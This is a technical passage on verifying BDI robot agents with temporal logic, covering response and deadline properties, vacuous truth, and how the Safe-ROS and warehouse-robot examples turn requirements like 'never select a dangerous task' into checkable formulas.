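| After hitting someone, never mop again | □(B(r, hit(visitor)) → □¬M) | The robot hits a visitor, the visitor leaves, and the robot goes back to mopping | Safety |
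| If someone is at risk, eventually stop | □(B(r, at_risk(visitor)) → ◇B(r, stopped)) | The robot believes a visitor is at risk and carries on forever | Liveness |
| If someone is at risk, stop within two states | □(B(r, at_risk(visitor)) → (B(r, stopped) ∨ ○B(r, stopped) ∨ ○○B(r, stopped))) | The robot believes a visitor is at risk and has not stopped two states later | Safety |

A plain prohibition is the easiest form to read and to check, but it is stricter than it looks. If someone walks in after the robot has chosen to mop, the formula is false even if the robot drops the intention in its next cycle. A specifier who wants to blame the robot only for its own choices needs a different formula.

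**Prohibition until a check.** Once the check has passed, the formula no longer restricts the robot. If the robot finds the hall empty on Monday, it can mop in a crowd on Tuesday without violating the formula. A ban that restarts whenever the robot believes someone is in the hall is written □(B(r, person(hall)) → (B(r, empty(hall)) R ¬M)).

Catalogues differ over whether the check has to pass eventually. The 2026 template for "avoid until" is ¬a U τ, where a is what the robot must avoid and τ is the event that ends the ban, so it includes the liveness requirement that τ eventually happens. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) instead uses "weak until" for communication, which allows the awaited event never to happen. In its example, the space-station robot Astrobee has to keep trying to reconnect after losing its signal. Strong until, the usual operator,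 would require the reconnection to succeed, which no robot can guarantee. For a ban on something dangerous, release or weak until is normally the right choice, because a robot that waits forever for a check endangers no one by waiting.

**Permanent ban after an event.** The inner □ keeps the ban in force after the robot drops the belief that triggered it. Without it, as in □¬(B(r, hit(visitor)) ∧ M), the robot could resume mopping as soon as it deleted the belief that it had hit someone. The 2025 space catalogue quotes the same pattern in structured English as "whenever a Robot shall never satisfy l1", where *a* is the event and *l1* the forbidden location. If an engineer should be able to return the robot to service, the release operator R must replace the inner □, as in □(B(r, hit(visitor)) → (B(r, repaired) R ¬M)). The programmer must then ensure that the robot does not still believe `repaired`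 from an earlier repair, because that belief would end the ban almost at once.

A response requirement has the form "if the robot believes that someone is at risk, it eventually stops." Alpern and Schneider call this form "leads-to" and class it as liveness. No test can refute it, since a robot that has ignored a visitor at risk for an hour may still stop in the next second. A model checker can, because the program has finitely many states. An endless run must therefore revisit some state, so the checker searches for a loop in which the robot believes that someone is at risk and never stops.

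Response formulas are common in work with AJPF. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) wrote contracts for the parts of a robot in first-order logic and translated those for its Gwendolen agent into formulas of the form □(H → ◇C), one for each waypoint. A response formula allows any delay between an alarm and the stop, and one stop can satisfy it for any number of earlier alarms. An old belief can also satisfy it. If the robot still believes `stopped` from last week when a new alarm occurs, ◇B(r, stopped) is already true.

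Adding a deadline to a response requirement makes it a safety property, because any run that misses the deadline has a bad prefix ending at the state where the deadline is missed. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* classifies reactions by their delay. In an instantaneous reaction, the robot must already be performing the required action in the state where it reaches the location, so starting one state later is a violation. A prompt reaction must follow soon after, and a delayed reaction may come at any later time.

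PSL can express the instantaneous and the delayed versions, but it would need ○ to express a limit of two states. The limit can still be checked because, as Lamport observed, extra variables can turn any safety property into a condition that must hold in every state. Here the extra variable is a counter that starts when someone is at risk, goes up by one in each reasoning cycle and returns to zero when the robot stops. If it passes two, the robot receives the belief `overdue`, and the formula to check is □¬B(r, overdue). The proof then depends on the counter being correct. A limit in seconds also needs a bound on how long one reasoning cycle takes, which neither PSL nor the agent's code contains.

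When a deadline matters only because something bad would happen after it, the formula can mention that event instead of a time. For example, □(B(r, at_risk(visitor)) → (B(r, stopped) R ¬B(r, hit(visitor)))) means that once a visitor is at risk, the robot does not hit them before it has stopped. This is a safety property that PSL can express. Proving it requires assumptions about how soon a collision can follow the alarm, because a model checker that may deliver percepts in any order will deliver `hit(visitor)` before `stopped`.

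### How "stop immediately" became "eventually" in Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS* (November 2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis took a single requirement about stopping from an English sentence to a working robot. The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner, intended for routine inspection at a UK nuclear site. A standard navigation package plans its path and issues velocity commands through the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. The package is unverified, and sensor noise or an error in the robot's estimated position can cause the robot to drive too close to an obstacle.

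Benjumea and colleagues therefore added a separate safety system with the power to overrule the navigation package. They gave it one rule: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. A short piece of Java code reads each laser scan, finds the smallest distance in it and sends the percept `too_close` if that distance is below 0.05 metres. The percept goes to a Gwendolen agent with a single plan, which in the notation used above is

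```
+too_close : {true} ← stop_moving; +stopped
```

The action `stop_moving` sends a stop signal to a small program, the orchestrator, that sits between the navigation package and the wheels. The orchestrator normally passes velocity commands through unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with commands for zero velocity.

#### From English to a formula

Benjumea and colleagues turned the rule into a formula using the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates a restricted form of English called FRETish into temporal logic. A FRETish sentence has fields for scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. By default, the requirement applies to the whole run and the timing is "eventually".

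Their sentence was "whenever too_close agilex_agent shall eventually satisfy stopped". In Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025), *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, a poster on the same project, the timing field is blank, which comes to the same thing. FRET produced G(too_close → F stopped), which is □(too_close → ◇stopped). For AJPF they wrote this in terms of the agent's beliefs:

□(B(agilex_agent, too_close) → ◇B(agilex_agent, stopped))

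AJPF reported that the program satisfies the formula. FRET could have handled explicit timing, but AJPF has no next operator, so Benjumea and colleagues used "eventually" instead and acknowledged the limitation. They suggest that future work extract the agent's code into a tool that checks real-time properties, as earlier work on vehicle platoons did.

PSL can also express the requirement with no delay, as □(B(agilex_agent, too_close) → B(agilex_agent, stopped)), but this formula is too strict for this program. The agent has to perform `stop_moving` before it adds `stopped`, so it will normally pass through a state in which it believes `too_close` but not yet `stopped`. In practice, "immediately" means something between the two formulas. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

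The change also replaced a safety property, "stop immediately", with a liveness property, the formula that AJPF checked. A robot that drives into a waste drum, pushes it across the room and stops ten minutes later satisfies that formula.

The distance of 5 cm is not in the formula either. It appears only in the Java code that turns laser scans into percepts. AJPF did not check that code, so the proof would still have succeeded if a programmer had typed 0.005 instead of 0.05.

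#### What makes the formula true

The plan adds the belief `stopped` directly after sending the stop signal, so the agent will believe that the robot has stopped even if the signal gets lost or the brakes fail. The gap between belief and fact affects most properties of this kind, but here a single line of the program creates it. AJPF's result is therefore close to a proof that the plan runs to its end.

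Without the step `+stopped`, the formula would depend on a sensor to report that the robot had come to rest, and AJPF could find a run in which the report never arrives. Dennis and colleagues dealt with such cases in their rescue example by writing the assumption into the formula. The same approach would give

□(A(agilex_agent, stop_moving) → ◇B(agilex_agent, stopped)) → □(B(agilex_agent, too_close) → ◇B(agilex_agent, stopped))

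with `stopped` now coming only from a sensor. This means that if the stop action always leads the agent to perceive that it has stopped, then the agent always ends up perceiving this after coming too close. The result is no stronger in practice, but a reader can see from the formula that somebody still has to test the brakes.

No step in the printed program removes the belief `stopped`. If nothing outside the program removes it either, the formula constrains the agent only at the first obstacle. At every later obstacle, the agent already believes that it has stopped, so the formula is true whatever the agent does.

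#### The orchestrator and the tests

Benjumea and colleagues also verified the orchestrator, since the agent's decision has no effect if the navigation package can override it. The orchestrator is a Python program, so they modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny proved automatically that the model outputs zero velocity whenever a stop request is in force and otherwise forwards each command unchanged. These are safety properties, and they cover part of the meaning of "immediately", because the next velocity command after a stop request becomes zero.

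The proof applies to the Dafny model, which is simpler than the behaviour that Benjumea and colleagues describe. In their description, the orchestrator resumes forwarding commands when no new stop signals arrive, whereas in the model a stop request stays in force until a message explicitly cancels it. The model's rule is more cautious, but the proof therefore does not cover the moment at which the real robot starts moving again.

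The evidence for how fast the robot stops comes from tests. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The navigation package brought it too close to obstacles so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the package's settings, and the safety agent still intervened several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They don't report the number of trials, the stopping times or the stopping distances, so the tests are stronger evidence that the robot stops than that it stops immediately.

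The simulation also modelled a different place from the laboratory, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes a student project that aims to simulate the laboratory itself, so that the same robot can do the same task in both.

### Formulas that hold because their condition never arises

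An implication "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so □(p → ◇q) holds on every run in which p never happens. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a system in which every request must lead to an acknowledgement. If the environment controls the requests and never makes one, the system passes even if it cannot acknowledge anything.

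Model checking of BDI agents is especially prone to this problem because beliefs about danger usually come from percepts, and during a check the percepts come from a verification environment that somebody has to write. Dennis and colleagues point out that without percepts they could have checked their search robot only in the case where it never sees a human, so their environment supplied both possible reports.

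Whenever the agent asks for percepts, the verification environment that Benjumea and colleagues print for Safe-ROS randomly returns either an empty set or a set containing only `stopped`. Nothing in the printed code produces `too_close`. If nothing in the complete environment does either, the agent never believes during the check that it is too close to anything, so its only plan never runs and the formula holds vacuously. They present the listing as a snippet, though, so the complete environment may well produce `too_close` elsewhere.

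The program is short, and its plan has no guard to fail and ends by adding the required belief, so the formula would very probably hold with `too_close` included. But it is unclear what AJPF's result contributes, because with the printed environment AJPF would have given the same answer for an agent with no plans.

There is a standard way to detect this. Gurfinkel and Chechik call a formula vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the system satisfies the whole formula. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to replace it with either "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and run the model checker again. There are two such tests for the Safe-ROS formula.

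- Replace ◇B(agilex_agent, stopped) with "false". The formula becomes □¬B(agilex_agent, too_close), "the agent never believes it is too close". This ought to fail. If AJPF proves it, the original formula held only because the alarm never came.
- Replace B(agilex_agent, too_close) with "true". The formula becomes □◇B(agilex_agent, stopped), "the agent believes again and again that it has stopped". If AJPF proves this, the agent ends up with that belief whether or not there was an obstacle.

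When the formula with "false" fails, the counterexample is a run in which the alarm occurs, and an engineer can read it to see how the agent responds.

According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Temporal antecedent failure* disputes the "always", noting that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem. A household robot's rule about gas leaks, for example, may pass vacuously because the house has no gas. The paper also notes that searching for vacuity can take very long for some logics. For a formula about danger to people, however, checking that the danger can arise in the model takes one extra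 run of the model checker, so there is little reason to skip it.

### The agent that does nothing

If a programmer deletes all the household robot's plans, the robot will never again intend to mop. It then satisfies the plain prohibition, the prohibition until a check, and the permanent ban on every run and in every environment. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety property can never require something to happen at some time, so no list of prohibitions on what the robot does can rule out a robot that does nothing. This is the vacuity problem again, but here the condition never arises because of the agent itself.

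A real program rarely has no plans, but an overcautious guard can have the same effect. Suppose the robot may mop only if it believes `empty(hall)`, and a spelling mistake keeps the camera software from ever reporting `empty(hall)`. The robot will never mop. The proof of the prohibition will still succeed, and no one will discover the mistake until the owner notices that the floor is dirty.

The usual remedy is to add a liveness property that requires the agent to do its job. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a typical one for a mobile robot, that it will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. For the household robot, a counterpart is

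□(G(r, mopped(hall)) → ◇B(r, mopped(hall)))

where the owner now asks for mopping in particular. The robot with no plans violates this, because it keeps the goal forever and never believes that the hall is mopped. Unfortunately, a well-behaved robot may violate it too. If a visitor sits down in the hall and never leaves, the robot cannot both respect the prohibition and finish the job. The liveness property therefore needs an assumption about people, such as □◇B(r, empty(hall)), that the robot finds the hall empty again and again. Even this may not be enough if the hall is empty only at moments when the robot is busy with something else.

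Where no reasonable assumption gives a guarantee, we can use a weaker test and have the model checker try to prove that the robot never intends to mop, □¬I(r, mopped(hall)). The test passes if the checker finds a counterexample, which is a run in which the robot does decide to mop. This establishes that the robot can decide to mop, which LTL cannot express. The test catches the spelling mistake and the missing plans, but not a robot that mops on only one run in a million, so it should supplement the liveness property rather than replace it.

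Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping the inspection robot does not guarantee a safe state, since it may stop beside a hazard. They concede that a hardware cut-off could do what their present agent does, but they want a later version to drive back to a door after an alarm. A requirement to reach the door is a liveness property, which a cut-off switch could not satisfy.

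## What it means for an agent to select a dangerous task

Dennis and colleagues say the most important thing to verify about a decision-making agent is that it "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". A BDI agent makes several choices for a single task. It adopts a goal, finds out which plans are applicable, commits to one of them and executes that plan's actions one at a time. Any of these steps could count as selecting the task. They can happen many cycles apart, and the agent's beliefs can change in between.

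### A warehouse robot with two plans

Suppose a warehouse robot, w, carries pallets through an aisle where people also walk. It has two plans for making a delivery:

```
1.  +!deliver : {¬B human(aisle)} ← lift(pallet); drive(aisle); +deliver
2.  +!deliver : {B human(aisle)}  ← go(gate); *empty(aisle)
```

If the robot does not believe that anyone is in the aisle, it lifts the pallet, drives through to the far end and records the delivery. Otherwise it goes to the gate and waits. The star is Gwendolen's "wait for" step, which suspends the intention until the agent believes whatever follows the star, in this case `empty(aisle)`, which a sensor reports.

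In Gwendolen, `deliver` is an achieve goal, so the interpreter keeps finding plans for it until the robot believes `deliver`. When the wait at the gate ends, the robot therefore evaluates both guards again. Exactly one guard is true at any time, so the robot can never choose plan 1 while it believes that someone is in the aisle.

In each cycle of Dennis's semantics for Gwendolen, the interpreter evaluates the guards, applies a plan, carries out the plan's first step and only then collects new percepts. The agent's beliefs therefore cannot change between the evaluation of the guards and the first step, but they can change before the second step, which comes at least one cycle later. In plan 1, the second step is the drive. The runs below assume that percepts update the belief base immediately, as in the EASS variant of Gwendolen.

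### Four readings of "selects"

PSL has operators for goals, intentions and actions. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) documents a later version that adds an operator for pending actions. This operator, ID(ag, f) or "intends to do", is true if the action f is among the steps still waiting in one of the agent's intentions. The four readings below use H as an abbreviation for B(w, human(aisle)).

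| "Selects" means | Formula |
|---|---|
| Adopts the goal | □¬(G(w, deliver) ∧ H) |
| Finds plan 1 applicable | □((G(w, deliver) ∧ ¬I(w, deliver) ∧ guard of plan 1) → ¬H) |
| Commits to plan 1 | □¬(ID(w, drive(aisle)) ∧ H) |
| Executes the action | □¬(A(w, drive(aisle)) ∧ H) |

PSL has no operator for applicability because the interpreter discards its list of applicable plans once it picks one. The second formula therefore expresses applicability through what remains visible, namely that the goal has no plan yet and the guard is true. For the warehouse robot, the guard is ¬H, so the formula reduces to "if not H, then not H" and would be true of any program. The formula is useful when the guard and the danger involve different beliefs. If the guard were ¬B blocked(aisle), the formula would check that the robot never believes a human is in the aisle without also believing that the aisle is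 blocked.

Some authors would call this a ban on dangerous desires. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) defines an agent's desires as its applicable plans and its intentions as the plans it has committed to execute.

The ID operator can also miss actions. Dennis warns that an action may already have left the intention by the time AJPF checks the formula. If AJPF checks only at the end of each cycle, this always happens to the first action of a plan, since Gwendolen applies the plan and executes that action in the same cycle. In plan 1 the drive comes second, so ID can detect it. If the programmer deleted `lift(pallet)`, the drive would come first, and the third formula would hold on every run only because ID missed the drive.

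### Run 1: someone enters after the choice

In the first run, the aisle is empty when the robot chooses its plan, and a person walks in while the robot is lifting the pallet.

| State | What has just happened | I(w, deliver) | ID(w, drive(aisle)) | Last action | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | An order has arrived, and the robot has not chosen a plan yet | no | no | none | no |
| s1 | The robot selected plan 1 and lifted the pallet, then saw someone enter the aisle | yes | yes | lift | yes |
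| s2 | The robot drove through the aisle | yes | no | drive | yes |
| s3 | The robot recorded the delivery, and the person left | no | no | drive | no |

The robot's sensors worked and its beliefs were correct. It drove towards a person it had seen because, as with the mopping robot, nothing required the interpreter to recheck the guard. The commitment formula fails at s1 and the execution formula fails at s2, and both failures indicate a real fault.

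In Gwendolen, a guard on a plan protects only the first step, so it does not make the whole plan safe. Whether later steps are safe depends on how long the earlier ones take. Lifting a pallet could easily take longer than someone takes to walk into an aisle.

### Run 2: someone enters after the drive

In the second run, the aisle stays empty until the robot has left it.

| State | What has just happened | I(w, deliver) | ID(w, drive(aisle)) | Last action | H |
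|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | An order has arrived, and the robot has not chosen a plan yet | no | no | none | no |
| s1 | The robot selected plan 1 and lifted the pallet | yes | yes | lift | no |
| s2 | The robot drove through the empty aisle | yes | no | drive | no |
| s3 | The robot recorded the delivery, and someone entered the aisle behind it | no | no | drive | yes |

The execution formula, □¬(A(w, drive(aisle)) ∧ H), fails at s3 even though both the choice and the drive were sound. This is because A stays true until the next action, and recording the delivery changes only the belief base. The formula would fail in the same way if the person arrived after the robot had been parked for an hour.

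This is a false alarm only if `drive(aisle)` ends when the robot reaches the far end. Stringer and colleagues explain that most BDI languages either suspend the whole agent until an action completes or let the agent start a process that the program has to track. If `drive(aisle)` only starts the motors, the robot may still be halfway down the aisle at s3, and the failure is a correct warning. The states in the table would be the same either way, so no formula using only these operators can distinguish the two cases.

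### Run 3: the robot waits

In the third run, someone is in the aisle from the start and never leaves.

| State | What has just happened | I(w, deliver) | ID(w, drive(aisle)) | Last action | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | An order has arrived while someone is in the aisle | no | no | none | yes |
| s1 | The robot selected plan 2 and went to the gate | yes | no | go | yes |
| s2 | The robot is waiting, and nothing changes from here on | yes | no | go | yes |

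The formula □(H → ¬I(w, deliver)) is too strict a way to forbid the dangerous delivery. It means that whenever the robot believes someone is in the aisle, it does not intend to deliver. The formula fails at s1, where the robot is standing safely at the gate, because the intention operator refers to the goal, and waiting at the gate is one of the robot's ways of pursuing that goal.

The goal-adoption formula fails even earlier, at s0, where the robot has the goal but no plan. Customers place orders without knowing who is in the aisle, so the robot could satisfy the formula only by refusing or dropping orders whenever somebody is there. This reading makes sense for goals that are dangerous in themselves, such as "ram the gate", but is too strict for a goal that the robot can pursue either safely or dangerously.

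### Forbidding the moment of choice

All the formulas tested so far forbid a situation, such as having a drive pending while someone is in the aisle. A choice is a change from one state to the next. PSL has no "next" operator, but the release operator can single out the change:

□((H ∧ ¬ID(w, drive(aisle))) → (¬H R ¬ID(w, drive(aisle))))

This means that if the robot believes someone is in the aisle and has not yet committed to driving, it does not commit before it stops believing this. Because release requires an overlap, the robot must pass through a state in which it no longer holds the belief and is still uncommitted. The guard will use the beliefs from that state in the next cycle.

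Replacing ID with A gives a formula about starting to drive:

□((H ∧ ¬A(w, drive(aisle))) → (¬H R ¬A(w, drive(aisle))))

The table gives the results for the three runs.

| Requirement while the robot believes someone is in the aisle | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never have the goal | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Never have a drive pending | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
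| Never commit to a drive | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Never have a drive as the last action | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Never start a drive | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

"Never commit to a drive" is probably the closest translation of "never select". The guard of plan 1 ensures that this property holds on every run of the program, and the property is compatible with Run 1. An engineer could prove it and truthfully report that the robot never selects a drive it believes to be dangerous, but the robot could still drive at people it can see.

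Run 1 violates both "never have a drive pending" and "never start a drive", while the other two runs satisfy both. The formulas give different results when a robot commits to driving, sees someone and cancels in time. This violates only the pending-drive formula, so I think the starting formula is usually the better requirement. However, it does not cover the second of two drives in a row, because A stays true throughout. In the warehouse program, `lift(pallet)` always separates consecutive drives.

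### Repairing the formula by recording the choice

A programmer can make a choice visible by having the plan write it into the belief base:

```
1.  +!deliver : {¬B human(aisle)} ← +crossing; lift(pallet); drive(aisle);
                                    *at(far_end); -crossing; +deliver
```

The robot now believes `crossing` from the cycle in which it chooses the plan until a sensor reports that the robot is at the far end. The formula □¬(B(w, crossing) ∧ H) fails on Run 1. It holds on Run 2 if the person enters after the robot has deleted `crossing`. If `drive(aisle)` only starts the motors, the formula also fails when a person walks in while the robot is still in the aisle, a case that A could not distinguish from one in which the person arrives later.

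This technique is common. The rover agent in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* adds the belief `going` just before it calls the action `move`. The belief `sent` in the rescue formulas of Dennis and colleagues works the same way, since the search robot adds it after sending a message.

Recording the choice improves the formula but does not change how dangerous the robot is. The proof also depends on the programmer adding `crossing` in every plan that drives through the aisle. If a third such plan omits it, the formula does not cover that plan.

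The verification environment creates a less obvious problem. According to Dennis, percepts in the standard environment for Gwendolen change only after the agent has performed an action, and adding a belief is not an action. Suppose the programmer removed `lift(pallet)`, so that the robot adds `crossing` in one cycle and drives in the next. On the real robot, somebody could enter between those cycles and the robot would drive anyway. AJPF would never try that run, because the percepts would stay the same during the check, so it would prove "never start a drive" for a program that can violate it. AJPF does find Run 1 in the version with `lift(pallet)`, because lifting is an action.

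Dennis considers the assumption fairly safe when the agent deliberates much faster than the world changes, which is often true of a robot whose cycles take milliseconds. A programmer can write an environment that changes the percepts at every request, but this gives the model checker many more runs to search. The assumption also affects waiting. A robot suspended at the gate performs no actions, so under the default it never sees the person leave.

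### Re-checking before each step

To change what the robot does in Run 1, the program has to check its beliefs again just before driving. Some languages have this check built in. In CAN, which extends AgentSpeak, every action has its own precondition, which the interpreter tests just before executing the action. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues extended CAN with an explicit environment. In each cycle, the environment changes, then the agent perceives it and takes one step, so the interpreter tests the precondition against beliefs from the same cycle.

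If `drive(aisle)` had the precondition ¬human(aisle), Run 1 would go differently:

1. At s0 the interpreter selects plan 1 and keeps plan 2 as a backup.
2. The robot lifts the pallet, and someone enters the aisle.
3. The robot perceives the person, so the precondition of `drive(aisle)` is false and plan 1 cannot continue.
4. The interpreter turns to the backup. The guard of plan 2 was false at s0 but is true now, so the robot goes to the gate.

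The drawback is that any step can now be the last one the robot completes, so someone has to work out what the robot should do after an interruption at each point. Here the robot arrives at the gate with a pallet on its forks, although the programmer may have written plan 2 for an empty robot. If no backup applies, CAN discards the intention, and the robot stays where it is with the pallet raised. A monitor outside the program can do the same re-checking at run time.

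### Splitting the task

Gwendolen has no preconditions on actions, but it evaluates guards whenever the agent needs a plan for a goal. Turning the drive into a goal of its own therefore produces a fresh check:

```
1.  +!deliver : {¬B human(aisle)} ← lift(pallet); +!cross; -cross; +deliver
2.  +!deliver : {B human(aisle)}  ← go(gate); *empty(aisle)
3.  +!cross   : {¬B human(aisle)} ← drive(aisle); +cross
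4.  +!cross   : {B human(aisle)}  ← *empty(aisle)
```

In Run 1, the robot now lifts the pallet, adopts the goal `cross`, finds that only plan 4 is applicable and waits where it is. When the aisle is empty, the interpreter looks again for a plan for `cross` and selects plan 3.

The program satisfies "never start a drive" whatever the percepts are. The robot drives only as the first step of plan 3. Gwendolen evaluates the guard of plan 3 and executes that step in the same cycle, before it perceives anything new. H is therefore false in the state just before any drive, as the formula requires.

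The argument no longer holds if the programmer inserts a step before the drive. Sounding a horn first, as in `sound(horn); drive(aisle)`, puts a round of perception between the guard and the drive and makes Run 1 possible again, even though it looks like a safety improvement.

Splitting also makes new mistakes possible. An achieve goal triggers a plan only if the agent does not already believe it, so plan 1 has to delete `cross` after each trip. Otherwise, the robot would skip the aisle on its next order and record a delivery it had not made. Gwendolen also has perform goals, which always trigger a plan but which the interpreter does not retry. If `cross` were a perform goal, the robot would treat the crossing as complete after the wait in plan 4 and again record a delivery it had not made.

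The drone program of Archibald and colleagues is a larger example of the same repair. In their first design, the drone patrols until it detects an object and then executes the action `return`, regardless of the weather. It has plans for parking in harsh weather, but they apply only during the patrol. The corrected version, which has seven plans instead of five, makes returning a separate task that the drone pauses when the weather turns harsh and resumes afterwards.

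### Other intentions between the guard and the action

So far the warehouse robot has had only one intention. With several, the interpreter may advance the others between two steps of the same plan. If it takes n intentions in turn, one step per cycle, the k-th step of a plan runs (k − 1)n cycles after the guard is checked. With five intentions, the robot's drive, which is the second step of the original plan 1, runs five cycles after the guard is checked instead of one, and a person can enter during any of those cycles.

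Another intention can also create the danger. Suppose the robot is also opening a side door for a group of visitors. Each plan's guard may be true when the interpreter selects that plan, but running both plans may still put visitors in front of a moving robot.

*CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, gives a worked example of such interference. A drone surveying a volcanic eruption analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The guards of both plans require free memory and free storage, and both are true at the start. The dust plan needs the memory first and the storage later, while the photography plan needs them in the opposite order. If each takes its first resource before the other has finished, neither can continue. Checks of the program text found nothing wrong, but model checking showed that the task does not always succeed. When Xu and colleagues made the drone finish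 with the dust before starting on the photographs, the task always succeeded, but the drone could no longer do both at once.

Gwendolen offers a lock, which makes the interpreter stay with one intention until the plan unlocks it. This closes the gap for other tasks, but in standard Gwendolen it also keeps the robot from updating its beliefs, because each new percept reaches the belief base through its own intention. If the robot locked the delivery before lifting the pallet, someone could step into the aisle in full view of the camera, the belief `human(aisle)` would stay in the queue, and the robot would drive. That drive would count as safe under every formula above that uses H.

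Replacing the belief operator with the percept operator, as in □¬(ID(w, drive(aisle)) ∧ P(human(aisle))), exposes this problem because P refers to the environment. The lock does not have this effect in the EASS variant.

### Sub-plans and commitment

When the split program selects plan 1, it commits to the goal `cross`, but the interpreter has not yet chosen how to achieve it, so the robot may still either drive or wait. The step `drive(aisle)` is not in the intention, so ID(w, drive(aisle)) is false. In a program with many layers of goals, most of the dangerous actions enter the intention late, under guards that the programmer wrote for the lower-level plans.

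A proof about the top-level choice therefore does not cover the choices made in lower plans. If the guard of plan 1 were the only check, and plan 3 had the guard `true`, the robot would choose `deliver` safely and then drive into an occupied aisle. A check in the lowest plan that contains the dangerous action covers every higher plan that leads to it, including any added later. A check at the top is still useful because it keeps the robot from lifting a pallet it cannot deliver.

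An achieve goal can also lead to several plan choices. After each failed attempt or completed wait, the interpreter evaluates the guards again without a new order or goal. A requirement about adopting goals therefore applies once per order, while a requirement about committing to plans applies every time the interpreter chooses one.

### Which applicable plan the interpreter takes

In the warehouse program, only one plan is ever applicable, so it does not matter how the interpreter chooses. Programmers often leave out guards that seem redundant, as in this shorter version:

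```
1.  +!deliver : {B human(aisle)} ← go(gate); *empty(aisle)
2.  +!deliver : {true}           ← lift(pallet); drive(aisle); +deliver
```

When someone is in the aisle, both plans are applicable. Gwendolen takes the first in the list, so the robot goes to the gate, and "never commit to a drive" holds on every run. Xu and colleagues point out that the semantics of BDI languages usually allow the interpreter to take any applicable plan. Under that rule, the program has a run in which the robot sees a person and chooses to drive.

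Both results are correct, but they cover different things. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* emphasises that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. The proof therefore holds for the robot as delivered, with this interpreter and plan order. It no longer applies if someone sorts the plans alphabetically, replaces the selection function (which Gwendolen allows) or ports the program to another language. A proof that allows any applicable plan still holds after these changes, but the check may report violations that the real robot would never commit.

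The readings differ here too. The formula about applicable plans fails for the shorter program even in Gwendolen, because the driving plan is applicable while the robot believes someone is in the aisle. A program that satisfies the formula does not depend on the order of its plans, so the formula is a good requirement for code that other people will edit, though it is stricter than necessary for the current robot.

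Backup plans make the missing guard riskier. In CAN, if the robot cannot reach the gate, the interpreter tries the other plan. That plan's guard is always true, so the robot drives into the occupied aisle. Gwendolen would instead record a problem goal.

*Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving taxi in which the order of the plans determines which of two hazards it responds to. If the human driver is not ready to take over, the taxi sounds an alarm and either brakes for an unavoidable obstacle or slows down in a harsh environment, such as an icy road. When both hazards are present, both plans are applicable, and the taxi brakes because that plan comes first. One stated requirement is that the taxi always performs `slow_speed` when it believes the environment is harsh and the driver is not ready. This requirement fails if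 both percepts can arrive together, because the taxi brakes instead. Swapping the two plans would break the corresponding requirement about braking.

The same issue arises when an agent chooses among intentions. Dennis notes that BDI languages generally contain no randomness, so the runs that AJPF explores branch only where several agents could act next or where percepts and messages can vary. For a single agent, AJPF follows only the order of intentions set by the interpreter's rule. The CAN tools explore every order, so they would find a run in which a visitor's door opens at the worst possible moment, even if the current interpreter always opened it earlier. Exploring every order takes a lot of computation. When Xu and colleagues added floors to the building that a simulated robot patrols, the time to construct the model grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours.

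## Believed danger and real danger

The rules for the warehouse robot are nearly all about its beliefs. They forbid it to drive when it believes someone is in the aisle, and a robot that runs over a person it has not noticed does not break them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, chose this kind of rule deliberately and built a general method on it. Verification traditionally aims to prove □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", where *bad* is a fact about the world. Fisher and colleagues want to prove that the agent never selects an intention that it believes will lead to something bad:

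B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ

In PSL, a named fact such as `unsafe` has to stand in for the prediction.

People want to know that a robot is safe and that it never intends to harm them. Fisher and Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, promise a proof that the robot never intends harm, but not a proof that it is safe. Instead, they claim that the robot "always tries to be safe".

### Reasons for proving something about beliefs

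The argument starts from the practical premise that nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. This is true, but a proof about the world can use an inexact model as long as it includes everything the world might do. Engineers can often get such a model by using bounds, such as the longest reaction time and the weakest brakes they will allow. The premise shows that any proof about the world rests on assumptions someone has to check, but it does not show that such proofs are impossible, so "never" in the slides is too strong.

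The next premise is that an agent's choices are much simpler than the physics around them. The pressure in a satellite's fuel line can take any value, but the agent only needs to know whether the thruster is broken. Separate code decides that by comparing the pressure with a threshold. The agent therefore moves among a limited number of discrete states, which a model checker can search completely.

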